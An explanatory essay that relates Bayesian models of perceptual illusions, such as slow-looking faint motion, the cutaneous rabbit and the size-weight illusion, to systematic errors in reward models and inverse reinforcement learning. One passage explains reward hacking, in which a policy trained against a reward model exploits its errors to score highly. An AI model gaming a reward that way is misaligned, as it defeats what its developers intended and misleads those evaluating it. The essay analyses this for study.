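# Systematic illusions in preference inference and what perception science predicts about them

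## Inferring a cause from ambiguous evidence, in vision and in preference learning

An inverse problem is the task of inferring the cause of an observed effect when several causes could have produced it. Vision is the best-studied example. A three-dimensional scene forms a two-dimensional image on the retina, and many different scenes could form the same image. The visual system still settles on one of them in a fraction of a second, which it can do only by relying on assumptions about what scenes are usually like. When those assumptions are wrong, people misperceive the scene, often in ways that vision scientists can predict.

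Working out what a person wants has the same structure. We infer preferences from choices, ratings and habits, and many different preferences would lead to the same ones. Some software now makes this inference. A reward model is a neural network that learns from comparisons between pairs of answers, made by people or by other AI systems, and gives each answer a score meant to represent how much people would prefer it. Developers then train language models to produce answers that score highly. Inverse reinforcement learning uses the behaviour of a person or other agent to infer the reward function (a numerical statement of what counts as good) that they are pursuing. Assistants that build a profile of their user from scattered remarks make a similar but looser inference. These systems also rely on assumptions, so their errors might be as systematic as visual illusions.

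### From an image to a scene

Kersten, Mamassian and Yuille (2004), in *Object Perception as Bayesian Inference*, point out that the same curved patch in an image could come from a strongly curved cylinder seen from high up, a flatter one seen from lower down, or a hollow one seen from another angle. A change in viewpoint can offset a change in curvature, so the image determines only the combination of the two. The image rules out some scenes, since a flat plane never projects as a curved patch, but many shapes remain possible.

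The idea that seeing therefore involves inference usually carries the name of Hermann von Helmholtz, the nineteenth-century German physicist and physiologist, although Cavanagh (2025), in *Unconscious Inference*, notes that Ibn al-Haytham preceded him by more than 800 years. Helmholtz, in *The Facts of Perception*, a speech of 1878, argued that sensations are signs of their causes and need not resemble them, any more than a word resembles what it names. The step from sign to object he had earlier called an unconscious inference, and he gave it the form of a syllogism. The major premise is a rule left behind by a long series of experiences that the person no longer remembers. The minor premise is the fresh sensation. (By 1878 he had stopped using the phrase, because Schopenhauer's followers used it for an idea he thought obscure and unjustified.)

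One of Helmholtz's examples involves touch. If you touch a table with two fingers and feel a grain of sand under each, you suppose that there are two grains. If you press the two fingers together with one grain between them, you may get the same sensations from the same two nerves, yet you suppose that there is one grain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hermann von Helmholtz*, he attributed the difference to what we know about the position of our fingers. He also held that people learn such knowledge, while the physiologist Ewald Hering thought much of it was inborn. The content of an assumption matters more for predicting errors than whether it was learned or inborn.

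Gigerenzer (2012), in *Unconscious Inferences*, describes a picture of shaded dots that look like hollows, but look like bumps when the page is turned upside down. A dot shaded on its upper part is a hollow if light comes from above and a bump if it comes from below. The visual system interprets the dots as if light came from a single source above. This was a safe assumption for most of mammalian history, but on a printed page it produces an error in a predictable direction. Knowing about an illusion doesn't help much either. Cavanagh observes that the two equal lines in the Müller-Lyer figure still look unequal after the viewer learns that they are equal.

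Some vision scientists reject this picture. *Information Is Where You Find It* presents the argument from ambiguity as textbook orthodoxy, then disputes its premise that vision is an ill-posed problem, one without a unique solution. If that is right, natural surroundings supply more information than a single flat image does, and vision is less like preference inference than it seems. *The case against probabilistic inference* grants that infinitely many shapes fit one retinal image but argues against the theory that the visual system picks the most probable. Cavanagh's reservation is that probabilistic accounts rank existing interpretations, whereas vision also has to generate them, and some of those it generates are odd. If a square hides the middle of a horse whose two ends are too far apart, viewers see one extremely long horse, although nothing in their experience of horses supports that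 interpretation. These disputes are mostly about what the brain computes. The comparison with preference inference needs only the weaker claim that observers rely on assumptions that can be stated and that predict the direction of their errors.

### Bayes' rule and the weighted average

Bayes' rule is the usual way of stating how assumptions and evidence combine. In words, the probability of a cause given the evidence is proportional to the probability of the evidence given that cause, times the probability that the cause had before the evidence came in. In symbols, for a cause C and evidence E:

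P(C | E) = P(E | C) × P(C) / P(E)

P(C) is the prior, and P(C | E) is the posterior. P(E | C) comes from the observation model, which is the observer's assumption about how causes produce evidence. When E is held fixed and C varies, P(E | C) is called the likelihood. The denominator only makes the posterior probabilities sum to one.

Suppose that a convex cylinder seen from above and a concave one seen from below fit an image equally well, and that the observer gives them prior probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The likelihoods cancel, so the posterior probabilities are also 0.8 and 0.2, and the preference for "convex" comes entirely from the prior. Yuille and Kersten (2026), in *Computer Vision and Its Relationship to Cognitive Science*, make the general point that the likelihood restricts which scenes could have produced an image, but a unique percept also requires a prior. They also distinguish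 belief from decision. If some mistakes are worse than others, the best answer may differ from the most probable one, even when the observer's beliefs are accurate.

When the quantity in question is a number and both sources of information follow normal (Gaussian) curves, Bayes' rule reduces to simple arithmetic. Ma, Kording and Goldreich (2022), in *Bayesian models of perception and action*, work through the case of a listener who judges where a sound comes from. The prior has mean μ and standard deviation σ₀. The listener's measurement x scatters around the true position with standard deviation σ. Define precision as one over the variance, so that J₀ = 1/σ₀² for the prior and J = 1/σ² for the measurement. The posterior is again Gaussian, and its mean is

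estimate = w x + (1 − w) μ, where w = J / (J + J₀)

The estimate is a weighted average of the measurement and the prior mean, so it lies between them. The posterior precision is J + J₀.

If sounds come mostly from straight ahead (μ = 0°, σ₀ = 10°) and the measurement has a standard deviation of 5°, then w = 0.8 and a measurement of 10° gives an estimate of 8°. If the measurement's standard deviation doubles to 10°, w falls to 0.5 and the same measurement gives an estimate of 5°. The bias toward the expected value grows as the evidence gets worse. This is the Gaussian case's most useful prediction, because an experimenter can test it by varying the quality of the evidence and measuring the bias.

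Biasing an estimate can reduce its error. For a sound at 10°, with the original noise of 5°, raw measurements average 10° and have a mean squared error of 25. The weighted estimates average 8°, but their standard deviation is only 4°, so their mean squared error is 4 + 16 = 20. For a sound at 30°, which is rare under this prior, the weighted estimate does much worse than the raw measurement (52 against 25). Kersten and colleagues make the general point that an ideal observer, which makes the best possible use of its information, performs best averaged over all stimuli and may still see illusions. Gigerenzer goes further and calls illusions a necessary consequence of intelligence. The arithmetic supports a more conditional claim, that the bias reduces average error when the prior matches the observer's environment. A listener who expects sounds from the front gains nothing from the bias in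 a room where they come from the side.

### From choices to preferences

Someone drives home by the long road every evening. They may like the view, dislike the motorway, or not know that the motorway is quicker. As with the grain of sand between two fingers, one observation has several possible causes. Here the causes also differ in kind, because the first two concern what the driver wants and the third concerns the planner, which is the process, rational or not, that turns wants into behaviour.

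Reward models work from the simplest sort of evidence, a choice between two answers. The usual observation model is the Bradley–Terry model, which comes from the statistics of paired comparisons. If answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the chance that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If two options have equal scores, the model gives each a 50 per cent chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring option's chance to about 73 per cent, and a two-point lead raises it to about 88 per cent. Training adjusts the network until the scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

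The formula contains only the difference between scores. Adding ten to every score leaves all the predictions unchanged, so we can't learn how good an answer is in absolute terms from any number of comparisons. This doesn't affect ranking, but ambiguity about what the score depends on is a worse problem. If raters prefer an answer that is both more accurate and more polite than its rival, the comparison doesn't show which quality led them to choose it, and a model that rewards politeness alone fits that choice just as well. A third ambiguity comes from assuming that a single scale of scores lies behind all the choices. If half the raters always choose A and the other half always choose B, the best-fitting difference is zero, as it would be if every rater were indifferent.

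Inverse reinforcement learning handles sequences of actions, where an action may matter for what it makes possible later. Write Q(s, a) for the total reward a person can expect after taking action a in situation s and acting as well as possible from then on. The standard observation model, noisy rationality, has people choose better actions more often, with random mistakes:

P(a | s) = exp(η Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(η Q(s, b))

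where the sum runs over all the available actions b. The number η measures how reliably the person picks the best option. At η = 0 choices are random, and as η grows they approach perfect optimality. With two options the formula becomes the Bradley–Terry model, with η absorbed into the scale of the scores.

Combining this likelihood with a prior over reward functions gives a posterior over what the person might want. In *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Niekum (2017) keep the whole distribution instead of a single best guess, because infinitely many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal, and multiplying a reward function by a positive number does not change which behaviour is optimal. Fixing the overall scale removes these two cases, but infinitely many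 others can remain. Brown and Niekum therefore draw many reward functions from the posterior and estimate how badly a robot's policy (its rule for choosing actions) would do under the less favourable ones. A hospital robot that has learned from demonstrations how to lift a patient could then ask for more demonstrations if the possible loss were too large.

That caution accounts for uncertainty about the reward, but not for the possibility that noisy rationality misdescribes the demonstrator. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, loosen the assumption somewhat. They place one prior on reward functions and another on how the agent acts given its reward, for instance by inferring η along with the reward. They report recovering preferences accurately even from agents whose behaviour is suboptimal under their own preferences. But the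 modeller still has to choose which kinds of mistakes are possible, and a later proof showed that behaviour alone cannot determine both the planner and the preferences.

A reward model has no separate prior to inspect. Yuille and Kersten remark that neural networks for vision often learn the posterior directly, without first learning a prior and a likelihood, and something similar holds for reward models. When the comparisons fit more than one interpretation, the one a reward model learns depends on its starting weights, its architecture and the mix of its training examples, and it takes experiments to find out which one it learned.

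### Training a policy against an inferred reward

Developers rarely infer preferences for their own sake. They go on to train a language model, which in this setting is also a policy, to produce answers with high scores. They usually add a penalty for drifting away from the model they started with. Let π₀(y) be the starting model's probability of giving answer y to some prompt, and π(y) the new one. Training seeks the π that maximises

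average of r(y) under π − β × KL(π, π₀)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average under π of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) and measures how far the new policy has moved. The solution is

π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

with Z chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. To see why, call this solution π′ and solve its formula for the reward: r(y) = β log(π′(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z. Substitute that into the objective and it becomes β log Z − β × KL(π, π′). The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when π equals π′. Real training comes only approximately to this point.

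A large β keeps the policy near the starting model, and a small β lets the reward dominate. η multiplies a value and β divides one, so high η and low β both mean sharper choices. The formula looks like Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the likelihood, although a reward is not the probability of any evidence. If a reward model overrates an answer by e, the odds of that answer against a correctly rated one rise by a factor of exp(e/β). For e = 2, the factor is about 7 at β = 1 and about 55 at β = 0.5.

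### Illusions and other errors

In both fields, an illusion can be defined as a systematic error that follows from the assumptions of an inference. Identifying an error requires a standard. Researchers can check the lines of the Müller-Lyer figure with a ruler. To test preference inference, they can simulate agents whose reward functions they wrote themselves, but with real people they have only indirect checks, and some disputes about whether a system has misread someone arise because there is no direct one.

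Random error is the easiest to distinguish from systematic error because it averages out. The listener's measurements of a sound at 10° fall on either side of 10°, while the weighted estimates centre on 8° however often the trial is repeated. A lack of data is harder to distinguish. It leaves the posterior wide, so the observer will often be wrong, but no one could predict the direction of the error without knowing the observer's assumptions. Lack of data and systematic error often occur together, because a prior has more influence when the evidence is weak.

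Reward hacking, in which a policy gets a high score by means that the people who set up the reward did not want, differs from an illusion. It can happen even when the reward model's errors are pure noise. Suppose the errors are normally distributed with mean zero and variance v, and are independent of an answer's true quality. By the formula above, the optimised policy favours overrated answers, and the answers it gives are overrated by v/β on average. With v = 1 and β = 0.5, selection alone produces an average overrating of two points. An illusion is present in the reward model before any policy has trained against it, and shows up on ordinary answers that nobody selected for their scores, though optimisation can also amplify it. Vision offers few parallels to reward hacking because, apart from camouflage, scenery does not adapt to the viewer's mistakes.

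Illusions can come from the prior or from the observation model, and the two kinds behave differently as evidence accumulates. The prior includes the assumptions that light comes from above and that things mostly move slowly, the second of which may explain why low-contrast objects look slow. In the Gaussian case, n independent measurements have a combined precision of nJ, so as n grows, the prior's weight and the bias it causes shrink toward zero. If the evidence does not bear on the question, as with the two cylinders, the prior keeps its influence no matter how many copies of the image arrive. Now suppose that the listener's prior is accurate but a blocked ear shifts every measurement 5° to the right, and the listener does not know it. More measurements bring the estimate closer to a position 5° to the right of the true one, while the posterior keeps narrowing.

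The same thing can happen with preferences. Suppose a person always values one option exactly one point above another, but chooses carefully in the morning (η = 2) and carelessly in the evening (η = 0.5). They will pick the better option about 88 per cent of the time in the morning and 62 per cent in the evening. A system that assumes η = 1 throughout will infer a difference of two points in the morning and half a point in the evening. It will wrongly conclude that the person cares four times as much about the choice in the morning, and more observations of the same kind would only increase its confidence.

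## Why low-contrast objects look slow

Faint patterns usually look slower than bold ones moving at the same speed. Vision scientists call this the Thompson effect, and it may help explain why drivers tend to speed up in fog. *Motion illusions as optimal percepts* (Weiss, Simoncelli and Adelson, 2002) attributes this effect and several other motion illusions to the assumption that things in the image mostly move slowly or not at all. The effect is a convenient test of whether a stated assumption can predict errors, because an experimenter can set both contrast and speed and compare the viewer's answer with the true speed.

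### One assumption and several illusions

Their model starts from changes in brightness. When a pattern slides past a point on the retina, the brightness there changes at a rate that depends on the pattern's speed and on how steeply its brightness varies from place to place. A visual system can work back from the change to the speed, but its measurements are noisy, and the noise matters more for a faint pattern because the changes are smaller. The model has Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ and a Gaussian prior over velocity, centred on zero, with standard deviation σₚ. For a pattern moving in one dimension at speed v, and leaving out the random scatter, the solution reduces to

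estimate = v × G / (G + σ²/σₚ²)

where G is the sum of the squared brightness gradients across the pattern. Halving the contrast halves every gradient and so cuts G to a quarter. The fraction that multiplies v is the weight w from the Gaussian formula, with a prior mean of zero. The model's only free parameter is the ratio of σ to σₚ.

Suppose the prior has a standard deviation of 5 degrees of visual angle per second and the measured speed is 10. If the measurement noise has a standard deviation of 2, the precisions are 0.25 for the measurement and 0.04 for the prior, so w is about 0.86 and the estimate is about 8.6. If lower contrast raises the noise to 5, the two precisions are equal and the estimate drops to 5.0. The low-contrast pattern would have to move at about 17 to look as fast as the high-contrast one does at 10. Experimenters usually measure the illusion by varying the speed of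 one pattern until the two seem to match.

The same prior distorts perceived direction. Someone who sees only part of a moving edge can tell how fast it moves at right angles to itself, but not whether it is also sliding along its length. Two edges at different orientations remove this ambiguity, since only one velocity fits both. Yet a narrow rhombus moving horizontally seems to move diagonally at low contrast, while a fat one seems to move horizontally at both high and low contrast.

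Earlier theories offered separate rules for such cases. Under one rule, the visual system finds the single velocity that fits both edges; under another, it averages the edges' separate motions. The Bayesian model gives both results from one calculation. Suppose a narrow rhombus moves to the right at a speed of 10, and the perpendiculars to its two pairs of sides lie 10° to either side of a 45° diagonal. The true motion has a component of 7.1 along that diagonal and 7.1 across it. The edges provide a lot of evidence about the motion along the diagonal and little about the motion across it.

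If each edge measurement at high contrast is 100 times as precise as the prior, the estimated velocity is 7.0 along the diagonal and 6.1 across it, about 4° from the true direction. If contrast then falls tenfold, each measurement is only as precise as the prior. The estimates fall to 4.7 and 0.4, so the rhombus seems to move almost along the diagonal, 40° from its true direction. The edges of a square-cornered rhombus are equally informative about both components of velocity, so both estimates shrink in the same proportion, and the shape seems to move more slowly but in the correct direction.

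Weiss and colleagues showed three people a series of faint rhombuses, from thin to fat, and the directions the viewers reported closely matched the model's predictions. The model also reproduced published results on plaids, which are pairs of striped patterns laid over each other. A plaid's perceived direction leans toward the stripes with the higher contrast, but less so when both sets have more contrast. For one kind of faint plaid, a viewer's reports were off by about 55°. Weiss and colleagues set the model's free parameter by hand for each experiment, which would be a serious weakness if the predicted patterns depended on its value. But changing it a hundredfold left the qualitative predictions for the rhombus intact, and no value could make the model predict that people would judge the direction of thin rhombuses more accurately than that of fat ones.

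The quantitative fit was weaker. When people compare two patterns, the perceived difference in speed depends mostly on the ratio of their contrasts, but in the model the absolute level matters too. Replacing physical contrast with perceived contrast, which rises less than proportionally with physical contrast, brought the model closer to the data. Weiss and colleagues acknowledged that they had no direct evidence for the shape of the prior or of the noise. *Constraining a Bayesian Model of Human Visual Speed Perception* reports that the prior that best accounts for people's judgements has heavier tails than a Gaussian and roughly follows a power law, which makes fast motion less improbable than the 2002 model assumed.

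### Taps that hop along the arm

Two taps at one place on the forearm, followed quickly by two at another, feel like four taps hopping from the first place to the second, some of them on skin that nothing touched. This illusion, called the cutaneous rabbit, occurs even when the skin in between is anaesthetised, so it must arise in the central nervous system. *A Bayesian Perceptual Model Replicates the Cutaneous Rabbit* (Goldreich, 2007) explains it by proposing that the brain expects objects touching the skin to move slowly. Two distant taps in quick succession imply a fast object, so the most probable compromise between the sensed positions and that expectation places the taps closer together.

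Goldreich and Tong (2013), in *Prediction, Postdiction, and Perceptual Length Contraction*, set out the calculation step by step. Let l be the measured distance between two taps, t the time between them, σₛ the noise in locating one tap, and σᵥ the standard deviation of the prior over speed. Then

perceived distance = l / (1 + 2(σₛ / (σᵥ t))²)

This is the same weighted average, again with a prior mean of zero. The 2 appears because a distance depends on two noisy locations, and σᵥt is the spread of distances that the prior makes plausible in the time available. In Goldreich and Tong's example, the measured positions are 3 cm and 7 cm, the taps are 0.15 seconds apart, σₛ is 1 cm and σᵥ is 10 cm per second. The perceived distance is about 2 cm instead of 4 cm, with the taps felt near 4 cm and 6 cm. If the interval grows to 0.35 seconds, the perceived distance rises to 3.4 cm, because the longer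 interval makes a 4 cm gap less surprising even though the evidence about location is no better.

The formula explained 80 to 95 per cent of the variance in five earlier studies, although Goldreich fitted its one constant separately to different sets of data. Comparing body parts is more informative. People can locate a touch to within about 1 cm on the forearm, 0.4 cm on the forehead and 0.1 cm on the finger, and the illusory shortening gets weaker in the same order. The fitted constants vary almost exactly as these acuities would require if the same speed prior applied everywhere on the body. This is good evidence for the role of sensory noise, though it comes from only three body parts.

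### Five predictions

The slow-speed prior suggests five predictions that can also be tested on systems that infer preferences. Some follow from Bayes' rule and others depend on facts about the observer.

1. Error grows as evidence weakens, as in the speed example. This follows from Bayes' rule as long as the prior stays fixed.

2. Error shrinks as relevant evidence accumulates. In the speed example, one measurement with a noise of 5 gave an estimate of 5.0. Four such measurements averaging 10 give 8.0, and sixteen give 9.4. This too follows from Bayes' rule, provided that the measurements are independent and the observation model is correct. People do misjudge the direction of plaids more when they see them only briefly.

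3. Errors lean toward what is common. Bayes' rule implies only that they lean toward what the observer treats as probable. Whether that matches what is common in the observer's surroundings is an empirical question, and even the lean can reverse: *Attractive and Repulsive Perceptual Biases Naturally Emerge in Generative Adversarial Inference* (2025) describes biases away from the expected value when the main source of uncertainty is noise inside the observer.

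4. One assumption produces several errors. This follows if the same prior enters several judgements, but an observer could have a separate prior for each. Weiss and colleagues proposed a test. If the free parameter is a stable trait of a person, people who greatly underestimate the speed of faint stripes should also make larger errors about the direction of plaids.

5. Knowing about the illusion does not remove it. This does not follow from Bayes' rule at all. An ideal observer who learned the true speed would use that information, and the error would disappear. The illusion persists only if the knowledge fails to reach the process that makes the estimate, as seems to happen with the Müller-Lyer lines. The nearest finding for the slow-speed prior comes from touch. According to Goldreich and Tong, people still underestimate the distance between rapid taps when an experimenter tells them to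 attend only to distance and ignore time. But an instruction to ignore timing is weaker than telling people the right answer.

*Optimization in Visual Motion Estimation* points out that, under the slow-speed theory, percepts are optimal in how they combine sensory data with prior knowledge, but the theory does not optimise the prior or the likelihood.

### Learning a different prior

If priors come from experience, new experience should change the errors. *Learning what to expect (in visual perception)* (Seriès and Seitz, 2013) reviews several experiments in which it did. In one, people judged the direction of faint moving dots, and two directions 64° apart came up more often than the rest. Within minutes, participants' reports shifted toward those two directions. On some trials the screen was blank, and when people thought they had seen dots, they tended to report the same two directions.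 Most had not noticed that some directions were more common.

A second experiment changed people's expectations about speed. Participants watched a field of parallel lines that moved either perpendicular to their length or obliquely. For a given speed across the lines, perpendicular motion is the slowest possible, so a slow-speed prior should favour it. At first, participants did report it too often when the lines were faint. Over five days, one group practised with lines moving at 4 degrees per second and another with lines moving at 8. Both groups took their tests at 4. The first group's bias did not change, while the second group's weakened and, after three days, reversed. Part of each day's change lasted until the next session.

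Other studies in the review compare people's expectations with their surroundings. Photographs contain more horizontal and vertical contours than oblique ones, and the prior inferred from people's judgements of orientation has a similar shape. At the edge of the visual field, where images mostly stream outward as a person moves forward, stationary objects often seem to drift outward. It is difficult to check whether an expectation of slow speeds also matches people's surroundings, because the speed of an image on the retina depends on movements of the eyes, head and body as well as on the scene.

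People do not always learn the right conditions for applying a prior. In one experiment, red and green dots moved in directions drawn from different distributions, one uniform and the other with two peaks. Participants formed a single expectation from all the trials and applied it to both colours. They formed separate expectations in a follow-up experiment in which both distributions had peaks and the pooled distribution was uniform. Not every perceptual assumption has to come from experience. Chickens raised with light from below interpreted shading the same way as other chickens, although human adults shifted their assumed light direction after touch gave them conflicting information about shape.

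The evidence that people can relearn their expectations about speed is also less consistent than the experiment with lines suggests. Sotiropoulos, Seitz and Seriès (2014), in *Contrast dependency and prior expectations in human speed perception*, had six people compare the speeds of striped patterns over five days, with four times as many fast trials as slow ones. The researchers expected the slow-speed prior to shift, but the Thompson effect did not change consistently. Their participants still saw some slow patterns during training, and they compared speeds, whereas those in the earlier study judged direction. Evidently, a few days of mostly fast motion can reverse one bias that the slow-speed prior explains without removing another.

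### Where contrast departs from the simple model

A prior centred on zero speed can only make a faint pattern look slower, but some experimenters have reported that low contrast makes a pattern look faster once it moves or flickers fast enough. One researcher found that the effect reversed at 8 cycles per second, failed to find the reversal in a later study with a colleague, and then found it again in a third study, where the rate at which it occurred depended on the width of the stripes.

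Sotiropoulos and colleagues tried to settle the question by testing speeds from 1 to 12 degrees per second at contrasts of 3, 15 and 95 per cent. Lower contrast generally made objects look slower, with no reliable reversal. However, the Bayesian model could not reproduce how the size of the effect changed with speed. As speed rose, the effect weakened when the two lowest contrasts were compared but grew when the two highest were compared. The model applies the same prior at every contrast, so speed should change the effect in the same direction in both comparisons. The fit improved when the researchers passed speed and contrast through a model of early visual filters before applying the prior, which raised the share of variance explained from 78 to 85 per cent. Part of the error in perceived speed may therefore come from the visual system's initial measurement.

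Experiments with dim light support that possibility. *Perceived speed at low luminance* (Freeman and Powell, 2022) reports that moving stripes looked faster when seen through dark filters. The dim stripes had to move 15 to 20 per cent slower to match the bright ones. The slow-speed prior could explain this if people measured speed more precisely in dim light. At first they seemed to discriminate speeds better in dim light, but this was because the stripes' apparent contrast varied with their speed, which gave people an extra cue. When the experimenters removed that cue, people discriminated speeds equally well at both light levels, but the dim stripes still looked faster by the same amount.

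Most Bayesian models of motion assume that measurements of speed are right on average, however noisy they are. Freeman and Powell concluded that early measurements differ in accuracy as well as precision. If dim light makes the measurements too high, taking more of them will not correct the error, just as more sounds would not help the listener with a blocked ear. Hassan and Hammett measured the apparent speed of low-contrast patterns at two light levels and went further, rejecting the Bayesian account of speed in *Perceptual biases are inconsistent with Bayesian encoding of speed*.

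The slow-speed prior has also been less successful with eye movements. In the Aubert-Fleischl effect, an object is supposed to look slower when people follow it with their eyes than when it crosses their view while their eyes stay still. Freeman, Champion and Warren (2010), in *A Bayesian Model of Perceived Head-Centered Velocity during Smooth Pursuit Eye Movement*, tested five people and found that they were worse at discriminating the speeds of objects they followed. All five also saw those objects as slower, as a prior centred on zero would predict. But Jörges and Harris (2025), in *Failure to replicate the Aubert-Fleischl effect*, found no sign of the slowing in 50 people who watched spheres in virtual reality, either in darkness or against a textured wall. Both results could be correct, since the earlier study used dot patterns rather than single spheres, but the effect would then be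 less general than the slow-speed account had implied.

### A different source for the same bias

In *But Still It Moves*, Rideaux and Welchman (2020) accept that people see faint patterns as slow but dispute the reason. They trained a small neural network, MotionNet, to classify the speed and direction of moving patches cut from 200 photographs. The training set contained eight speeds in equal numbers, so slow motion was no more common than fast. On the slow-speed account, the network should not have favoured slow motion. Yet it underestimated the speed of low-contrast stripes and made the same mistake as people about the narrow rhombus.

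Rideaux and Welchman could look for the cause inside their network, MotionNet, because they had built it. Each unit multiplies its input by learned weights and then adds a learned constant. Lower contrast shrinks the weighted input but not the constant, so the answer depends more on the constants, which favoured slow speeds in the trained network.

They traced this preference to the structure of still photographs. Neighbouring points in a natural image tend to have similar brightness, so the brightness at each point on the retina changes less when the image moves slowly than when it moves fast. Low contrast across a moving sequence is therefore weak evidence of low speed, even if all speeds are equally common. The correlation between speed and this kind of contrast was only 0.19 in a sample of 5,000 sequences, but when the researchers reversed it in the training images, a new network judged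 faint patterns to be faster. Sharpening the images, which makes neighbouring points less alike, weakened the preference for slow speeds, and blurring them strengthened it.

They also trained one network on a world where slow motion was up to twice as common as fast motion, and another on a world where the proportions were reversed. Both networks still judged faint patterns to be slow. This is strong evidence that the bias in MotionNet doesn't come from seeing more slow motion than fast in training. People could have the same bias for a different reason, so the researchers looked for a case in which the two explanations predict different results.

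A Bayesian model multiplies the prior by the likelihood, so the prior has more influence when the signal is less precise. MotionNet adds the constant to the signal, so the constant's influence depends on the signal's strength. Low contrast makes a signal both weaker and less precise, so the two models predict the same bias. If a pattern's speed varies from frame to frame while its average speed and contrast stay the same, the signal becomes less precise but not weaker. A slow-speed prior should then make the pattern look slower, but MotionNet's mechanism should not.

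Eight people compared the speed of ordinary striped patterns with that of low-contrast patterns and patterns whose speed varied. They saw the low-contrast patterns as slower but showed no clear bias for the variable ones. The slow-speed prior predicted a larger bias for the variable patterns than for the low-contrast ones, because people judged the variable patterns less precisely. Rideaux and Welchman concluded that the visual system had learned how speed relates to contrast, and that the familiar Bayesian models rest on "the wrong source of prior knowledge." They did not reject Bayesian explanations in general. An observation model can include the knowledge that low-contrast sequences tend to be slow, even when the prior gives every speed the same probability.

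The human evidence doesn't settle which mechanism is responsible, and both may contribute. Results from eight people are only limited evidence that a bias is absent, and when Freeman and Powell added external noise to their displays, discrimination got worse and the patterns did look slower. The experiment in which people practised with fast lines also favours an adjustable speed prior, although fast, faint lines could also have weakened a learned link between faintness and slowness.

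The dispute still shows that an accurate description of a bias can name the wrong cause. MotionNet underestimates the speed of low-contrast objects, as if slow motion were expected, but the frequency of slow motion in its training set did not cause this bias. Adding fast examples left the bias in place, while reversing the relation between contrast and speed reversed it. Correcting such a bias therefore depends on knowing its cause. The same problem arises with a reward model that favours a certain kind of answer. That kind of answer may be common in its training data, but testing whether its frequency causes the bias requires changing the frequency, holding the other features of the data fixed, and retraining the model.

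## The size-weight illusion and biases away from the expected

If you lift a large box and a small box that weigh the same, the small one feels heavier. The French physician Augustin Charpentier described this size-weight illusion in 1891. Pisu, Graf and Adams (2025), in *The size-weight illusion and beyond*, note that it persists even when the lifter knows that the weights are equal. At first people use more force on the large object than on the small one. After a few lifts they match their force to the true weights, but the small object still feels heavier.

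The weighted average that explains why faint moving patterns look slow predicts the opposite of the size-weight illusion. Large things are usually heavier than small ones. Bays (2024), in *Weight illusions explained by efficient coding based on correlated natural statistics*, found a correlation of 0.67 between the volume and mass of everyday liftable objects, both on logarithmic scales. Suppose that two boxes each weigh 400 grams, that you expect the large one to weigh 600 grams and the small one 200, and that your estimate is 80% felt weight and 20% expected weight. The large box should then seem to weigh 440 grams and the small one 360. People instead report that the small box feels heavier, which is why some researchers have called the illusion "anti-Bayesian".

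### How a prior can push estimates away

One proposed explanation keeps Bayes' rule but changes the assumption about measurement. It draws on efficient coding, the hypothesis that a sensory system represents common values more precisely than rare ones because it has a limited number of neurons and works best by using more of them for common values. For example, people detect small changes in tilt more easily near horizontal and vertical, the orientations they see most often, than near the diagonals.

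Wei and Stocker (2017), in *Lawful relation between perceptual bias and discriminability*, combine efficient coding with Bayesian decoding. Let p(θ) be the frequency of a value θ, and let J(θ) be the Fisher information, which measures how precisely the internal signal represents θ. (With constant Gaussian noise, it is the precision J of the earlier formulas.) Their coding rule makes √J(θ) proportional to p(θ), so if one value is twice as common as another, the noise in measuring it has half the standard deviation.

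The observer then uses the same p(θ) as a prior. Suppose that a signal comes from a value somewhat above the peak of a bell-shaped prior. The system represents values further out coarsely, so a wide range of them could have produced the signal. It represents values nearer the peak finely, so only a narrow range of those could have. The likelihood therefore has a long tail pointing away from the peak. The prior pulls the estimate back, but under this coding rule the tail has the larger effect on the posterior mean. When the noise is small and mostly internal, the average error is

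b(θ) ∝ (1/p(θ)²)′

where the prime means the slope with respect to θ. For a normal prior with mean μ and standard deviation s, 1/p(θ)² is proportional to exp((θ − μ)²/s²), a U-shaped curve whose lowest point is at μ. Its slope is proportional to (θ − μ) exp((θ − μ)²/s²), which is negative below the mean, zero at the mean and positive above it. With a positive constant of proportionality, low values look lower than they are and high values look higher.

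Prat-Carrabin and Woodford, in *Bias and variance of the Bayesian-mean decoder*, separate the two influences. For small noise, and for an observer who reports the posterior mean,

b(θ) = (1/J(θ)) × [p′(θ)/p(θ) − J′(θ)/J(θ)]

The first term in the brackets pulls estimates toward values that are common under the prior, and the second pushes them toward values that the system represents less precisely. For example, if the prior is normal with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10, the true value is 10, and the measurement noise there has a standard deviation of 2, then 1/J is 4 and p′/p is −0.1, so the prior contributes −0.4. If precision is the same everywhere, the second term is zero and the estimates average 9.6. If precision follows Wei and Stocker's rule, the second term contributes +0.8 and the estimates average 10.4, so the error has the opposite sign even though the prior and the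 noise at that point are the same.

Bays applied this idea to the boxes. At 400 grams, the small box weighs much more than is usual for its size, so repulsion makes it feel even heavier. The large box weighs less than is usual for its size, so it feels lighter. He fitted the model to data from an earlier experiment in which 30 people compared cubes of equal mass and different volume. The model reproduced the illusion, how it grew with the difference in volume, and much of the variation in how consistently people judged each pair.

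### When attraction wins and when repulsion wins

The source of the noise affects the direction of the error. *An efficient Bayesian observer model of attractive and repulsive temporal context effects* distinguishes noise in the stimulus, such as a mixture of orientations in one display, from noise inside the observer, such as the noise caused by a brief presentation. Noise in the stimulus widens the likelihood without skewing it, which gives the prior more influence and strengthens attraction. Internal noise is symmetric in the system's own units, but those units are unevenly spaced, so the likelihood becomes lopsided and can produce repulsion. According to Neuroscience News' *New Theory of How the Brain Generates Our Perceptions of the World*, this prediction matched published biases in perceived orientation and in the perceived fineness of stripes.

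A neural network gives a cleaner demonstration because an experimenter can control exactly where the noise enters. In *Attractive and Repulsive Perceptual Biases Naturally Emerge in Generative Adversarial Inference*, a network learned to reconstruct striped patches whose orientations clustered around horizontal and vertical. Its reconstructions shifted toward those two orientations when there was noise in the images, and away from them when noise was injected into its internal code. Stronger noise in the internal code shifted them further away.

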